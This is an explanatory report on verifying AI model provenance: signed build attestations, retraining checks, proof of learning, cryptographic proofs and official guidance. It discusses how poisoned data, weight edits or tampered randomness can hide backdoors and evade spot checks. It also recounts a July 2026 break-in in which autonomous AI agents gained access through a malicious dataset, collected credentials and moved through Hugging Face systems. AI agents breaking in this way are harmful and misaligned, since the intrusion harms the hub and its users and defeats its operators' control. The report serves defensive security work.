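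A build attestation is a signed record of how a program produced a model. In CoSAI's wording, it states that model X came from process P with inputs I, according to identity A. The record is more convincing if A is an independent service that ran the training, because a dishonest publisher would then have to deceive or compromise that service.

Even an honest service can only record which data it used, not whether the data was clean. Good records can still make scanning easier, because activation-matched fine-tuning works best with a clean model related to the suspect model, and a reliable attestation would identify the exact model the publisher started from. The OpenSSF signature format didn't support such details in June 2025, but Maruseac and colleagues planned to add information about training data, model versions and hardware.

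### Checking the training itself

The most direct way to check a publisher's account is to repeat the training. If the publisher releases the data, code, settings and random seeds, someone else can train the model again and compare the weights. This takes about as much computation as the first run.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For Souly and colleagues' largest model, with 13 billion weights and 260 billion training tokens, that comes to about 2 × 10²² operations. A graphics processor sustaining 400 trillion operations per second would need about 14,000 hours.

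Repeating a training run may not produce identical weights, even if nobody has tampered with either run. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors, and these differences can grow over many training steps. Developers can force a fixed order, but this slows training, and both runs may still need the same kind of hardware. If the checker accepts small differences instead, an attacker may be able to hide a change among them.

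Proof of learning, an approach from 2021, requires less computation. The developer saves the model at regular intervals and records which data was used in each interval. A checker then repeats the training for a few intervals and compares the results with the saved copies. Repeating ten of 1,000 intervals would take about 1% of the computation used for the full training. For a model with 13 billion weights stored at two bytes each, the 1,000 saved copies would take up at least 26 TB.

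Spot checks of provenance records can easily miss a small change. If an attacker tampered with one of 1,000 intervals, repeating ten at random would find it 1% of the time. The checker would have to repeat 950 for a 95% chance of finding it. Researchers have also found ways to forge these records.

A developer could use a cryptographic proof to show that a model's weights came from a stated training procedure without revealing the training data. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the training itself, so the method is currently impractical for large models.

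These methods all test whether the training followed its description. They could expose a publisher who secretly added poisoned examples or edited the weights afterwards, but not one whose declared dataset already contained such examples. The check must also cover the source of any random numbers, because Goldwasser and colleagues describe backdoors that can be planted by tampering with them.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

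A hub can also become unsafe without a dishonest publisher. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of the company's infrastructure that July. A malicious dataset first ran code on a machine that processes datasets. The agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal groups of computers over a weekend. Hugging Face didn't initially know which model controlled the agents. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its models had been involved (Fortune, 2026).

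Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or Spaces (the applications it hosts), which is weaker than verifying that they are unchanged. It made the stronger claim about its own published software, which it described as "verified clean".

The company used AI tools to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and separate real damage from decoys. According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, the only customer-facing data compromised was in five datasets containing solutions to cybersecurity tests. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that the absence of an unauthorised package among the published software doesn't show that the intruders lacked the access to publish one.

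Signatures would have let users check the models without relying on the hub's investigation. A valid signature from the publisher would have shown that a model's files were the ones the publisher had signed, even if the intruders had controlled the whole hub and erased its logs. For an unsigned model, a user could have made a similar check only with a hash recorded before the break-in. Hashes displayed on the hub afterwards would have been weaker evidence, because an intruder who could change a file might also have changed its hash.

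Signing would not have prevented the break-in, because the attacker could have signed the malicious dataset. If the attacker had stolen a publisher's signing key, they could also have signed altered models, so publishers should keep signing keys away from the hub. As a precaution, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens, which let programs act on behalf of an account.

### What official guidance asks

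Official advice treats provenance checks and scans as complementary. NIST's July 2024 guidance on secure AI development asks organisations to verify the integrity, provenance and security of any model they acquire, and to scan and test it before use. In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and its partners, including the UK and Australian cyber agencies, advised organisations to inspect an acquired model in a separate, secure environment before running it on their normal systems.

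For a model that will run in a critical system, Reese and colleagues recommend in the final TrojAI report, from January 2026, that a dedicated red team, which tests systems by attacking them, or a certification body also examine the model before deployment. They want organisations to choose data sources carefully and filter the model's inputs and outputs while it runs. They consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet all the outside data and models it uses.

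An organisation can turn some of this advice into rules that software enforces. CoSAI suggests a deployment policy that lists the signers the organisation trusts, and the policy can also ban pickle files regardless of who signed them. A rule about backdoors is harder to write, because none of this guidance sets a maximum error rate for a scanner or defines how much testing is enough.
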